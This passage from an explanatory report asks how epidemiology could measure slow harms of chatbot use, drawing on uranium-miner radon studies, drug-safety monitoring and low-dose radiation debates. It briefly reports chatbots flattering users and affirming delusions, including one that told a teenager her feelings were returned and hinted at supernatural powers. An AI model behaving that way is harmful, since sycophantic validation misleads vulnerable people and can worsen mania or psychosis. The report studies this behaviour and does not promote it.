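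*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with mania and delusions of grandeur after a week without sleep. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

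That sequence fits the first reading, but much of her history fits the second. She had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, and mood disorder ran in her family. She was also drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and had probably caught a virus. About two months later she became depressed, and her diagnosis was bipolar disorder. The late nights are ambiguous because lost sleep can both trigger mania and be an early sign of it.

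*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man for whom the order of events is clearer. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment when he started spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot could not have started his illness, though it may have hindered his recovery. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

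Doctors have also described a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychotic illness who fell ill after prolonged conversations with a chatbot. This is more suggestive, but everyone who has a first episode lacks a history of earlier ones. In the 185 reports, raters suspected a new mental illness in 44.9% of cases, although they often disagreed about this. Of the 95 users who reported for themselves, 52 already had a psychiatric diagnosis and eight had a psychotic disorder. (The form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses.)

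Both readings can be partly right. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychiatrists can already record AI use as something that set off an episode or kept it going. A chatbot might bring forward an illness that would have come later, or turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief. The formal model of delusional spiralling shows that a chatbot's agreement could do this in principle, but the model cannot be used to identify which patients it happened to.

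If chatbots only supply the subject matter of delusions, the same number of people should develop psychosis as before, but with different delusions. If chatbots cause psychosis, more people should develop it, or develop it sooner. Testing this requires comparing the number of cases with the number that would have occurred without chatbots.

### What drug-safety monitoring would require

Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects too rare for trials. They collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers, none of whom has to prove that the drug was responsible. Analysts then look for reactions that are unusually common among a drug's reports:

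reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 4% of reports about a new drug mention psychosis, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 4. Such a signal is a reason to investigate. It is not a measure of risk, because a newspaper story can raise the ratio by prompting people to report. Investigators go on to ask whether patients improved after stopping the drug, and compare the cases with the number they would expect without any effect:

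expected cases = people exposed × years of exposure × background rate

At an illustrative rate of 30 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people each year, about 300,000 of ChatGPT's billion users would have one even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised the risk by a tenth, there would be another 30,000 cases, and no doctor could tell which patients they were. A collection of 185 volunteered reports cannot show whether ChatGPT has no effect or raises the risk by a tenth.

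| What monitoring needs | What exists for chatbots |
|---|---|
| A denominator: how many people had the exposure, and how much | Companies publish user totals, but data on heavy users who come to no harm are lacking |
| A background rate: how many would fall ill anyway | Rates for whole populations, which may not fit the people who use chatbots most |
| A case definition: who counts as a case | No agreed definition |
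| A reporting channel | Support groups and incident databases, but no established equivalent of drug-reaction reporting |

"AI psychosis" has no settled definition, and Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people already use the term for mania without psychosis and for intense emotional dependence. Incident databases have a similar problem. The OECD database entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) classifies the Danish study itself as an incident or hazard, although the study found 38 possible cases of harm among nearly 54,000 patients. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the example on self-harm combines a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI and an assessment of chatbot personas, none of which is an individual case.

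Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with personal experience to agree on a working definition. They also suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme, which people in the UK use to report suspected drug reactions. Among other questions, they propose asking patients how they respond to periods without the chatbot. This would be similar to investigators checking what happens after a patient stops taking a drug.

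### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis?

Companies can search far more conversations than any support group can collect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for a typical week. The last column applies them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
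|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(For users, the suicide figure counts only explicit signs. For messages, it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.)

OpenAI wrote definitions, had outside mental health experts review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. One person can appear in more than one row. The company warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results and that later figures may not be comparable.

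False alarms are a particular problem with rare events. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a system detects 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and over 40% of those would be false alarms. The share of false alarms can also vary a lot. Two of Moore and colleagues read every message that their labelling model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones.

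Detection systems also miss people. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny human review team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

The number of weekly users has since grown to more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and then to over a billion. If the 2025 shares still held, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

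A weekly share doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The 2025 estimate for signs of psychosis or mania could mean anywhere from 560,000 people, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. The share also doesn't show what ChatGPT contributed, since someone may write about suicide because they were already suicidal, and the reply may lead them to help.

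## How should exposure be counted, and how long might harm be delayed?

To study a harm that builds up, researchers need a unit of exposure and a rule for how much last week's exposure should count compared with last year's. Studies of uranium miners have long had both. Parikh and colleagues write that the right measuring instruments for AI do not exist yet.

### Counting radon in uranium mines

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and breathing its decay products can cause lung cancer. Researchers add up a miner's exposure in working level months, a unit that combines the concentration of these decay products in the air with the time spent breathing them. A working level is a standard concentration, and one working level month is 170 hours of work at that concentration. Two months at 5 working levels and 25 months at 0.4 working levels both come to 10 working level months.

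The largest study of this kind, *Radon and lung cancer in the pooled uranium miners analysis (PUMA)* (Kelly-Reif, Bertke and colleagues, 2023), combined seven cohorts from Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany and the United States. Of the 119,709 men included, 7,754 died of lung cancer. The researchers estimated exposure from company records and expert judgement for the early decades, and mostly from measurements of the air in the mines for later ones.

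In the simplest analysis, the rate of lung cancer deaths was 22% higher for every 100 working level months of radon exposure. But the size of the association depended on when and how fast a miner was exposed. The table shows how much each working level month added to the relative rate, compared with one received slowly and 5 to 15 years earlier.

| Time since exposure | Weight | Concentration (working levels) | Weight |
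|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 years | 1 | Below 0.5 | 1 |
| 15 to 25 years | 0.77 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 25 to 35 years | 0.54 | 1 to 5 | 0.42 |
| 35 years or more | 0.39 | 5 or more | 0.17 |

By these estimates, 10 working level months spread over 25 months would add about six times as much to the relative rate as the same total received in two months. Part of this difference may come from poor data, because concentrations were highest in the early years, when estimates of them were least certain. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to record how quickly an exposure builds up as well as its total.

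### Why researchers leave out recent exposure

Kelly-Reif and colleagues left out the most recent five years when they added up a miner's radon exposure. Suppose a miner received 2 working level months a year from his 20th birthday to his 40th. By his 42nd birthday his total is 40, but the analysis counts only the 34 he received before he turned 37. It counts all 40 from his 45th birthday.

This gap is called a lag. Lung cancer takes years to develop and kill, so last year's radon is very unlikely to have caused this year's death, and counting it would make the comparison between miners less accurate. *The application of lag times in cancer pharmacoepidemiology* (2023), a review of research on medicines, adds that lags can reduce two kinds of bias. People may start taking a drug because of early symptoms of an undiagnosed cancer, or a doctor who prescribes the drug may find a cancer that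 was already there. In both cases, the person starts the drug shortly before the diagnosis, but the drug didn't cause the cancer.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. A person in the early stages of depression may sleep badly and spend the nights talking to a chatbot, weeks before seeing a doctor. Leaving out the last two months of use would remove much of this misleading exposure. But if a chatbot can bring on an episode within days, it would also remove the exposure that caused it.

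The association between an exposure and a later outcome can depend on when the exposure is measured. In *Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome*, Wagner, Grodstein and colleagues (2021) analysed records of 19,415 American nurses. A higher body mass index roughly 12 to 24 years before their first cognitive test was associated with poorer cognition, while a higher index in the last few years before the test was associated with better cognition. Wagner and colleagues attribute this reversal to reverse causation, since developing dementia can make people lose weight. A single average over the whole period would have mixed the two associations.

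The five-year lag for radon is a convention that Kelly-Reif and colleagues chose in advance to make their results comparable with earlier studies. They did not estimate it from the data. Studies of miners also disagree on when the risk per unit of exposure is highest. PUMA found the peak 5 to 15 years after exposure, while *Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners* (Grosche, Kreuzer and colleagues, 2006) found it after 15 to 24 years. German miners later contributed almost half of PUMA's lung cancer deaths.

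### What would the unit be for AI?

Researchers could measure exposure in minutes, messages, sessions or flattering replies, and the choice can change which of two people seems more exposed. The table shows an invented week for a programmer and for someone going through a divorce.

| Measure | Programmer | Person going through a divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 20 | 4 |
| Replies received | 400 | 80 |
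| Sessions | 5 | 14 |
| Flattering replies | 8 | 40 |

The programmer has five times as much exposure in hours, but the other person has five times as much in flattering replies. The right measure depends on the suspected harm. If chatbots make people lonelier by taking up their evenings, hours are a sensible unit. Flattering replies fit better if the concern is belief drift. For loss of skill, it would make sense to count the tasks a person hands over completely. Sessions might be a good unit for studying a habit of turning to the chatbot whenever something goes wrong.

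Existing results give only hints about which units matter. In the two-week trial without AI, participants' usual minutes of use made no difference. In the survey of young adults, feeling dependent was linked more clearly to how often people used chatbots than to how long each session lasted.

Hours of use are the easiest of these to collect, but they leave out the intensity of exposure, like recording a miner's time underground without the concentration of radon. *What to Do When Accumulated Exposure Affects Health* (2019) addresses the general problem, in which the total dose causes the effect but researchers have measured only the duration of exposure. If one person's chatbot flatters in 10% of replies and another's in 60%, their doses could differ sixfold even if they use it for the same number of hours.

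Even hours of use are hard to measure well. Parikh and colleagues note that people misjudge their own digital habits, so researchers need to check survey answers against logs or data from phones. Companies' logs record use directly but include only people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only from cigarette buyers.

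Researchers could estimate a person's dose of flattery much as they estimated early miners' doses of radon, by combining each miner's work history with the estimated level in each mine. Testers would measure how often each version of a chatbot flatters. Researchers would then multiply that rate by the number of replies the person had received from that version, and add up the results. Someone with 300 replies from a version that flatters 40% of the time and 300 from one that flatters 10% of the time would have a dose of 120 + 30 = 150 flattering replies.

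This method is weak because a chatbot does not flatter everyone equally. Stored profiles of users, for example, made some models much more sycophantic. An average for each version would understate the dose for some people and overstate it for others. Scoring every reply would be more accurate but require access to private conversations and a reliable way to tell flattery from deserved agreement.

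### Exposure through other people's AI

People can be exposed to AI without ever opening a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, the pollution in the shared air, and personal exposure, the pollution an individual breathes in. Ambient AI exposure includes the algorithms that rank a person's news feed, assess their insurance claim or determine how long they wait in an emergency department. Personal AI exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot for advice.

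Most of the slow harms considered here come from a person's own use of AI, but some may come from another person's use, which affects who can serve as a comparison group. If a man asks a chatbot about every argument with his wife, she may feel the effects without using it herself. A study that counted her as unexposed would understate the difference between users and non-users. Epidemiologists use the term interference for cases where one person's exposure changes another person's outcome.

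For personal exposure, Parikh and colleagues list five things to measure:

- access, such as having a device and an internet connection
- which AI systems the person uses
- intensity, meaning how often and how long they use them and whether use is rising or falling
- purpose, such as work, health or emotional support
- dependency, or how far they rely on the systems

Purpose is the easiest of these to overlook. Parikh and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,163 American adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but only 17% used AI for health. Recording someone only as "a daily user" doesn't show whether they ask AI about recipes or suicidal thoughts.

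Dependence is difficult to treat as an exposure because it may also result from use. If researchers include it in the dose, people who have already been harmed will automatically have higher doses, and the dose will seem to predict the harm. Recording dependence separately at each date is safer, because researchers can then see whether it rose before or after the amount of use did.

### Giving some weeks more weight than others

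Once they have a unit, researchers can add up a person's exposure in a way that depends on when it happened. The standard formula for weighted cumulative exposure is

WCE(*u*) = Σ *w*(*u* − *t*) *X*(*t*), summed over all past times *t* up to *u*,

where *u* is the present week, *X*(*t*) is the exposure in week *t*, and *w*(*u* − *t*) is the weight for exposure that happened *u* − *t* weeks ago. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the plain total.

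In an invented example, Mia and Tom each used an AI system for five hours a week for 12 weeks. Mia's 12 weeks end this week, while Tom's ended 26 weeks ago. The table compares their exposure under three sets of weights.

| Weights | Mia (still using it) | Tom (stopped 26 weeks ago) |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every week | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Halving every four weeks | 27.5 hours | 0.3 hours |
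| Rising from 0 now to 1 at 26 weeks, then falling to 0 at 52 weeks | 12.7 hours | 47.3 hours |

If the weights halve every four weeks, Mia's total is 5 × (1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + …), with 12 terms in the brackets. Tom's most recent hours have a weight of only 0.011. These weights would suit an effect that wears off, such as a change in mood. Weights that peak after half a year would suit a harm that takes months to appear, such as losing friends one has stopped calling. If the harm is delayed in this way, Tom is at greater risk than Mia, and a study that counted only current use would classify him as unexposed.

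Nobody knows the right weights for AI, so researchers would have to estimate them. A simple way is to divide the past into blocks, such as the last four weeks, the 22 weeks before that and the 26 weeks before that. Researchers could total each person's hours in each block and put all three totals into a regression. The coefficient for each block is its weight. But the weights jump at the edges of the blocks, so an hour 26 weeks ago might count for much more than an hour 27 weeks ago.

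Splines remove the jumps. A spline is a smooth curve made of short pieces that join at points called knots. Researchers write the weight for exposure ℓ weeks ago as a mixture of fixed curves *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on:

*w*(ℓ) = θ₀ + θ₁*B*₁(ℓ) + … + θₖ*B*ₖ(ℓ)

The data determine the θs, which set how much of each curve goes into the mixture. Putting this into the formula for weighted exposure gives

WCE = θ₀*H*₀ + θ₁*H*₁ + … + θₖ*H*ₖ,

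where *H*₀ is the person's plain total and each other *H* is a total weighted by one of the fixed curves. Researchers can calculate every *H* from the usage record in advance and then estimate the θs with ordinary regression. More knots let the curve bend more, but too many make it follow random noise. Wagner and colleagues tried between one and five knots inside the time window and chose among them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

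Kelly, Salter and Pratt (2023), in *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology*, reviewed 19 studies that used such weights for medicines. Among people with rheumatoid arthritis who took glucocorticoids (anti-inflammatory drugs), recent doses affected the risk of infection most, but doses from up to two and a half years earlier still contributed. An earlier analysis of the sleeping pill flurazepam found that doses more than ten days old had no effect on the risk of falls, as the researchers had expected from how quickly the body clears the drug. A chatbot's compliment has no comparable clearance rate from which to predict how long its effect will last.

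Estimated weights fitted better than conventional measures of exposure in ten of the 11 studies that compared them, and the other study found no difference. That is a good record, although the method's developers co-wrote about half the studies that used estimated weights.

Weights can also be negative, which is useful for an exposure that may help at first and harm later. In a study of paracetamol and flare-ups of lung disease, the estimated weights changed from protective to harmful within days. A chatbot might similarly ease loneliness on the night it is used but leave the person with fewer friends months later. A study that used only total exposure could find no effect because the two cancel out. But Kelly and colleagues warn that the estimated curve can be unstable when the true association is weak or absent, particularly for the most recent exposure, so a negative weight may be noise.

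### Letting dose and delay vary together

Weighted cumulative exposure still assumes that two hours in a week count exactly twice as much as one. The first hour might instead do most of the damage, or use might be harmless until it displaces sleep. A distributed lag non-linear model drops this assumption. Gasparrini (2013), in *Modeling exposure–lag–response associations with distributed lag non-linear models*, replaces the weight times the dose with a single function of both:

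total effect at time *u* = Σ *g*(*X*(*u* − ℓ), ℓ), summed over all delays ℓ.

The function *g* gives the risk for each combination of dose and delay. To estimate it, researchers choose one set of curves for dose and another for delay, then multiply every curve in one set by every curve in the other. Three curves of each kind give nine products, each with its own coefficient.

Gasparrini applied this to 3,347 uranium miners from the Colorado Plateau, 258 of whom had died of lung cancer by the end of 1982. He first assumed that the logarithm of risk rose linearly with the yearly radon dose. Under that assumption, the best-fitting model gave every past year the same weight, so the delay seemed to have no pattern.

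Gasparrini allowed the effect of dose to curve and found that risk rose with doses up to about 50 working level months a year, then levelled off. Risk peaked 11 years after exposure and seemed to disappear after 30 to 35 years. This delay had been missed in the first analysis because it assumed a straight line, and a few very high exposures largely determined the slope. A study of chatbots could miss a delay in the same way if the effect of use levelled off after an hour a day and a few participants used one for ten hours.

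The table shows the practical difference for a miner who received 20 working level months a year for ten years. It gives the estimated rate of lung cancer deaths compared with no radon exposure, with 95% confidence intervals for the flexible model.

| When the exposure happened | Plain total | Dose and delay both flexible |
|---|---|---|
| In the last 10 years | 1.05 | 1.52 (1.31 to 1.76) |
| 10 to 19 years ago | 1.06 | 2.05 (1.70 to 2.48) |
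| 30 to 39 years ago | 1.06 | 1.04 (0.64 to 1.70) |

In the flexible model, the risk for a miner with 15 years of such exposure peaked about five years after the exposure ended. If a harm from chatbots followed a similar course on a shorter timescale, a trial that took its last measurement on the last day of use would miss the peak.

The apparent end of the risk after 30 to 35 years is less certain than the peak. The interval for the oldest exposure includes a 70% increase. In PUMA, which had 30 times as many lung cancer deaths, exposure from 35 or more years earlier still had 39% of the weight of exposure from 5 to 15 years earlier. Some estimates exclude such old exposure. *Lung cancer mortality attributable to residential radon in Germany*, for example, uses a risk model based on radon from 5 to 34 years before diagnosis.

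### What the data have to contain

Exposure records have to cover a period at least as long as the delay. ChatGPT is about four years old, so no study of its users can yet estimate a ten-year delay. Researchers can also rule out long delays by accident. In all the drug studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, the weights given to past exposure fell smoothly to zero at the end of the time window. That is reasonable for a drug that leaves the body, but doing the same in a chatbot study with a one-year window would mean assuming that use more than a year ago does no harm.

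Gaps in the records also make exposure hard to count. If someone switches from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's logs will show only that they stopped using ChatGPT. Wagner and colleagues dealt with missing and inaccurate measurements by estimating each woman's complete body-weight history from the measurements they had, then applying the statistical weights to that history. This works well for body weight, which changes gradually, but chatbot use can go from nothing to hours a day in the week of a breakup.

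Some error in exposure data may be tolerable if researchers only want to estimate how long harm is delayed. Peskoe, Spiegelman and Wang (2019), in *There is no impact of exposure measurement error on latency estimation*, found that in linear models researchers can often estimate the delay from inaccurate exposure data, but cannot reliably estimate the size of the effect.

Researchers also need people with different histories of use, such as people who started at different times, stopped, came back or changed how much they used a chatbot. If everyone in a study has used one for five hours a week for two years, they all have the same recent and older exposure, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Comparing Mia and Tom is informative because they had the same total exposure at different times.

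Finally, there have to be enough cases. Gasparrini tested the method on simulated data with about 150 to 600 cases and it worked reasonably well, but it can work less well on real data. Kreuzer, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifetime excess absolute risk for lung cancer due to exposure to radon*, give results for the PUMA miners hired in 1960 or later, 1,217 of whom died of lung cancer. Radon exposure from 15 to 24 years earlier had 0.64 times the weight of more recent exposure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 2.43, so even with this many deaths the researchers could not tell whether the weight fell or rose with time since exposure.

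Observing enough cases of a rare harm from chatbots would require an enormous study. To see 300 first episodes of psychosis, for example, researchers might have to follow about a million people for a year. Loneliness is easier to study because every participant has a score and so contributes information at every survey.

Researchers with less data can use a simpler measure, such as average use over the past four weeks. Gasparrini (2016), in *Modelling Lagged Associations in Environmental Time Series Data*, found that such averages are workable only when the delay is fairly short and researchers average over the right period.

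### Trying many delays and reporting the best

A researcher who doesn't know how long harm is delayed might try lags of one week, one month, three months and a year, then report whichever gives the clearest result. *Lagging Exposure Information in Cumulative Exposure-Response Analyses* reports that choosing the lag with the largest effect can exaggerate the effect, while choosing the one that fits the data best can make the confidence interval too narrow, because the interval is calculated as if that lag had been chosen in advance. Both problems tend to get worse when each person's exposure varies little over time, as it would for someone who uses a chatbot for an hour every day.

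Flexible models have this problem too. In some of Gasparrini's simulations, exposure had the same effect at every delay, yet choosing the best model by the AIC produced a false delay pattern in 16% to 23% of data sets. Using a stricter criterion almost never produced a false delay pattern, but it often missed real curves in the effect of dose.

Research on diesel exhaust shows how much results can depend on the choice of lag. According to *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*, the original analysis of lung cancer in miners emphasised a 15-year lag and did not report results for a five-year lag, which two earlier studies had favoured. With the five-year lag, lung cancer rose much less steeply with exposure. The 15-year lag may still be right, because a lag that is too short counts irrelevant exposure and can make a real effect look weaker. But readers needed both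 results to judge how much the finding depended on the lag.

Fixing one lag in advance, as the PUMA team did, prevents this kind of selection, but latency may differ between people. One user might withdraw from friends within a month and another only after two years. *Lagging Exposure Information* shows that when latencies vary, a single fixed lag makes the estimated effect too small. The paper instead estimates the spread of latencies together with the effect, and applies this method to textile workers exposed to asbestos.

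For chatbots, a reasonable compromise would be to name one main time window before seeing the data and publish the results for all the others too. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing several plausible windows and always showing the estimated weight curve. They also note a common rule of thumb that models whose AIC scores differ by less than 4 points fit equally well. If models with different windows score that closely, the study has not established which delay is right.

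### Where the comparison with radon fails

A miner's dose depends mainly on the mine and the shift, whereas chatbot users set their own dose and may raise it because they already feel worse. This is the problem of confounding again, and weighting past exposure does not correct it. Researchers can combine weighting with the marginal structural models used in the opioid study, as did a study of HIV patients that Kelly and colleagues cite. Miners could also limit their dose by quitting, and Kelly-Reif and colleagues adjusted for length of employment to reduce the resulting healthy-worker survivor effect.

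Unlike radon, a chatbot also adapts to what each user writes, so two people who spend an hour a day with the same product may receive quite different treatment. Parikh and colleagues point out that this breaks a standard assumption in epidemiology, that an exposure is the same for everyone who has it. An average effect per hour could combine the effects of frank criticism on one user and constant praise on another, without being accurate for either user.

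Another difference is that AI can benefit people. Researchers can treat every working level month of radon exposure as a potential harm, but an hour with a chatbot might teach someone statistics or keep them from calling a friend. Parikh and colleagues expect that moderate use may help and extreme use may harm. They caution that the comparison with pollution risks making ordinary use look like a disease. If researchers recorded the purpose of use, they could estimate separate effects for an hour of tutoring and an hour of consolation.

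The most practical difficulty is that chatbots change between measurements. Conditions in mines changed too. The average radon concentration was 2.9 working levels across all uranium miners in the PUMA study, but 0.5 among those hired in 1960 or later. Researchers could allow for this because they had an estimate for every year and radon itself stayed the same. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025, a user could have kept spending the same number of hours with it while its responses changed within days. To adjust for this, researchers would need to know which version each person used on each date and how that version behaved.

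Newer models have already replaced the ones tested in the trials published in 2025 and 2026. The three-week trial of flattery used GPT-4o, and the month-long trial of friendliness used Llama-3.1-70B. The results are still good evidence about how people respond to a given amount of flattery or friendliness, but weaker evidence about what an hour with a current chatbot does. Estimates of long delays will always be the most out of date, because researchers can only learn what happens two years after use by studying people who used the models of two years ago.

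## Is there a safe amount of use?

No study has established whether there is a number of hours below which chatbot use does no harm. Radiation researchers have much better data, but after decades of debate they still disagree about whether a harmless dose exists, and regulators have had to set exposure limits without an answer.

### Three views of low doses

High doses of radiation cause cancer. Scientists disagree about low doses, where any extra cases are hard to find among the many cancers people get anyway. Under the linear no-threshold model, extra risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so a hundredth of the dose carries a hundredth of the extra risk. Under a threshold model, doses below a certain level do no harm. Hormesis is the idea that something harmful at high doses can be beneficial at low ones.

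Some of the best evidence for the linear model comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the UK and the US who wore radiation badges. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on 309,932 of them, 28,089 of whom died of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood). The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% for each gray of cumulative dose (a gray is a unit of absorbed radiation). Few workers come near one gray. The average exposed worker received about 21 milligrays (thousandths of a gray), which would raise the rate by about 1%.

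The researchers then repeated the analysis using only lower doses.

| Cumulative doses included | Rise in death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–200 milligrays | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0–100 milligrays | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 milligrays | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 milligrays | 130% | −133% to 406% |

In INWORKS, risk rose more steeply with radiation dose below 50 milligrays than over the full dose range. If there were a threshold at 50 milligrays, risk should barely rise with dose below it. Below 20 milligrays, the data are compatible with harm, no effect or benefit, so a threshold remains possible only at very low doses.

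Thresholds are uncontroversial for some other kinds of radiation damage, such as skin burns, which require the death of many cells. The classic argument for a cancer threshold comes from people who took in radium, many of them American women who painted watch dials with radium paint and shaped their brushes with their lips. The threshold's chief defender was Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who began studying radium cases in the 1930s. Among 2,383 people with measured radium in their bodies, all 64 bone sarcomas (a type of bone cancer) occurred in the 264 whose skeletons had received more than 10 grays. By the rule of three, the true rate among the other 2,119 could still have been as high as 1.4 per 1,000.

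Such a pattern could also arise without a true threshold. If smaller doses take longer to cause a tumour, people with low doses may die of something else first. Supporters of this idea call it a practical threshold. Rowland (1994) plotted the time each bone sarcoma took to appear against the person's radium intake and found that the plot did not support the idea.

The doses are uncertain too, because researchers estimated them from the radium still in people's bodies some 40 years later, according to *Bone sarcoma in humans induced by radium*. The follow-up was also incomplete because it ended while most of the dial workers were still alive, about 30 years before Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues (2021) published *Radium Dial Workers*. That team is now tracing the deaths of 3,276 workers up to 2019.

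Hormesis has the weakest support of the three. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes a report of unusually low cancer mortality around Misasa, a Japanese spa known for its radon. Six years later, another report compared Misasa residents with high and low radon levels in their homes and found no difference. Other regions with high natural radiation and little cancer tend to be at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

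Carol Marcus, a professor of nuclear medicine at UCLA, defends hormesis. In 2015, she and two others petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop relying on the linear model. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation rules, according to its July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*.

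### When something else causes the low-dose effect

Confounding can also make low doses look more harmful than they are. Cao, MacNaughton and colleagues (2017) point out in *Radon-induced lung cancer deaths may be overestimated due to failure to account* that many miners in radon studies also breathed diesel exhaust, which causes lung cancer. They estimate that adjusting for the exhaust would cut the official figure of 21,100 American radon deaths a year by 9% to 26%. In the Chinese and French cohorts, the estimated effect of radon fell to zero.

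This correction is uncertain because Cao and colleagues had no diesel measurements from those mines and used levels from others. They also cite a combined analysis of 13 European studies of radon in homes, where mining equipment cannot explain the results. In those studies, the risk of lung cancer rose by 16% for each additional 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre.

*Mortality of a cohort of French uranium miners* (Tirmarche, Raphalen and colleagues, 1993) compared miners' lung cancer deaths with those of French men in general. The ratio rose by about 0.006 for each working level month of radon exposure, but the fitted line started at 1.68 for miners with no exposure. Something other than radon, such as smoking, had probably raised their risk. At 10 working level months, the line reaches about 1.74. An analyst who assumed that the ratio started at 1 would attribute the whole excess to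 radon and get a slope about 12 times too steep.

In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, depression scores were higher among daily AI users than non-users but rose no further with heavier use. If AI use caused the difference, most of the harm would come from fairly light use. But if people who take up AI differ from those who don't, the same pattern would appear even if AI did no harm.

Richardson and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing nuclear workers with each other. They had no smoking records, so they repeated the analysis without lung cancer, and the rise per gray fell from 52% to 46%. It fell to 43% when they also left out cancer of the lung lining, which asbestos can cause. They then checked deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease strongly linked to smoking but not known to result from low doses of radiation. If workers with higher doses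 had smoked more, these deaths should have risen with dose. The estimated rise was only 12% per gray, though the interval ran from −43% to 68%. These checks make smoking and asbestos unlikely explanations for most of the result.

### What came of the American review

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and a principle based on it, which requires exposures to be "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Under ALARA, a nuclear plant must make reasonable efforts to reduce doses even when they are already below the legal limit.

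The Commission's proposed rule keeps the linear model and drops ALARA. The agency found no alternative model ready for use and no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer. It cited an analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (about 10 milligrays for the gamma rays most nuclear workers encounter). The annual limit for workers is 5 rem.

McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the main dose limits would stay the same. Instead of ALARA, the Commission would require specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to adding a second rule to a road that already has a speed limit, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The American Institute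 of Physics reported that the final rules were expected in November 2026 and that the Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA.

Critics object to the policy while accepting the model behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* defends both the linear model and ALARA. Katy Huff of the University of Illinois argued before the proposal that the commissioners needed better data before loosening the rules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026).

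The Commission and its critics therefore agree on the curve, and better data on it would not settle their disagreement about how much effort a very small risk justifies.

### How to set a limit without knowing the shape

One way to set a limit is to decide how much risk is tolerable. When the Commission revised its rules in 1991, it set the workers' limit so that the risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of dying at work in other industries. This requires an estimate of risk at each dose, but not proof that any dose is safe.

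For many chemicals, regulators have looked for the highest tested dose with no observed harmful effect. They then divide it by safety factors, commonly including a factor of ten for differences between people. This method is weak because a small study is more likely to miss an effect, and so tends to give a higher "safe" dose.

In a hypothetical trial, people use a chatbot for 0, 5, 10 or 20 hours a week. The true shares who become lonely are 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% respectively, so each weekly hour adds one percentage point and there is no threshold. The table shows what researchers would conclude if their results matched these rates exactly.

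| People in each group | Doses with a significant effect | Highest dose with no observed effect | Lower limit of the benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 hours | 10 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 200 | 10 and 20 hours | 5 hours | 3.8 hours |
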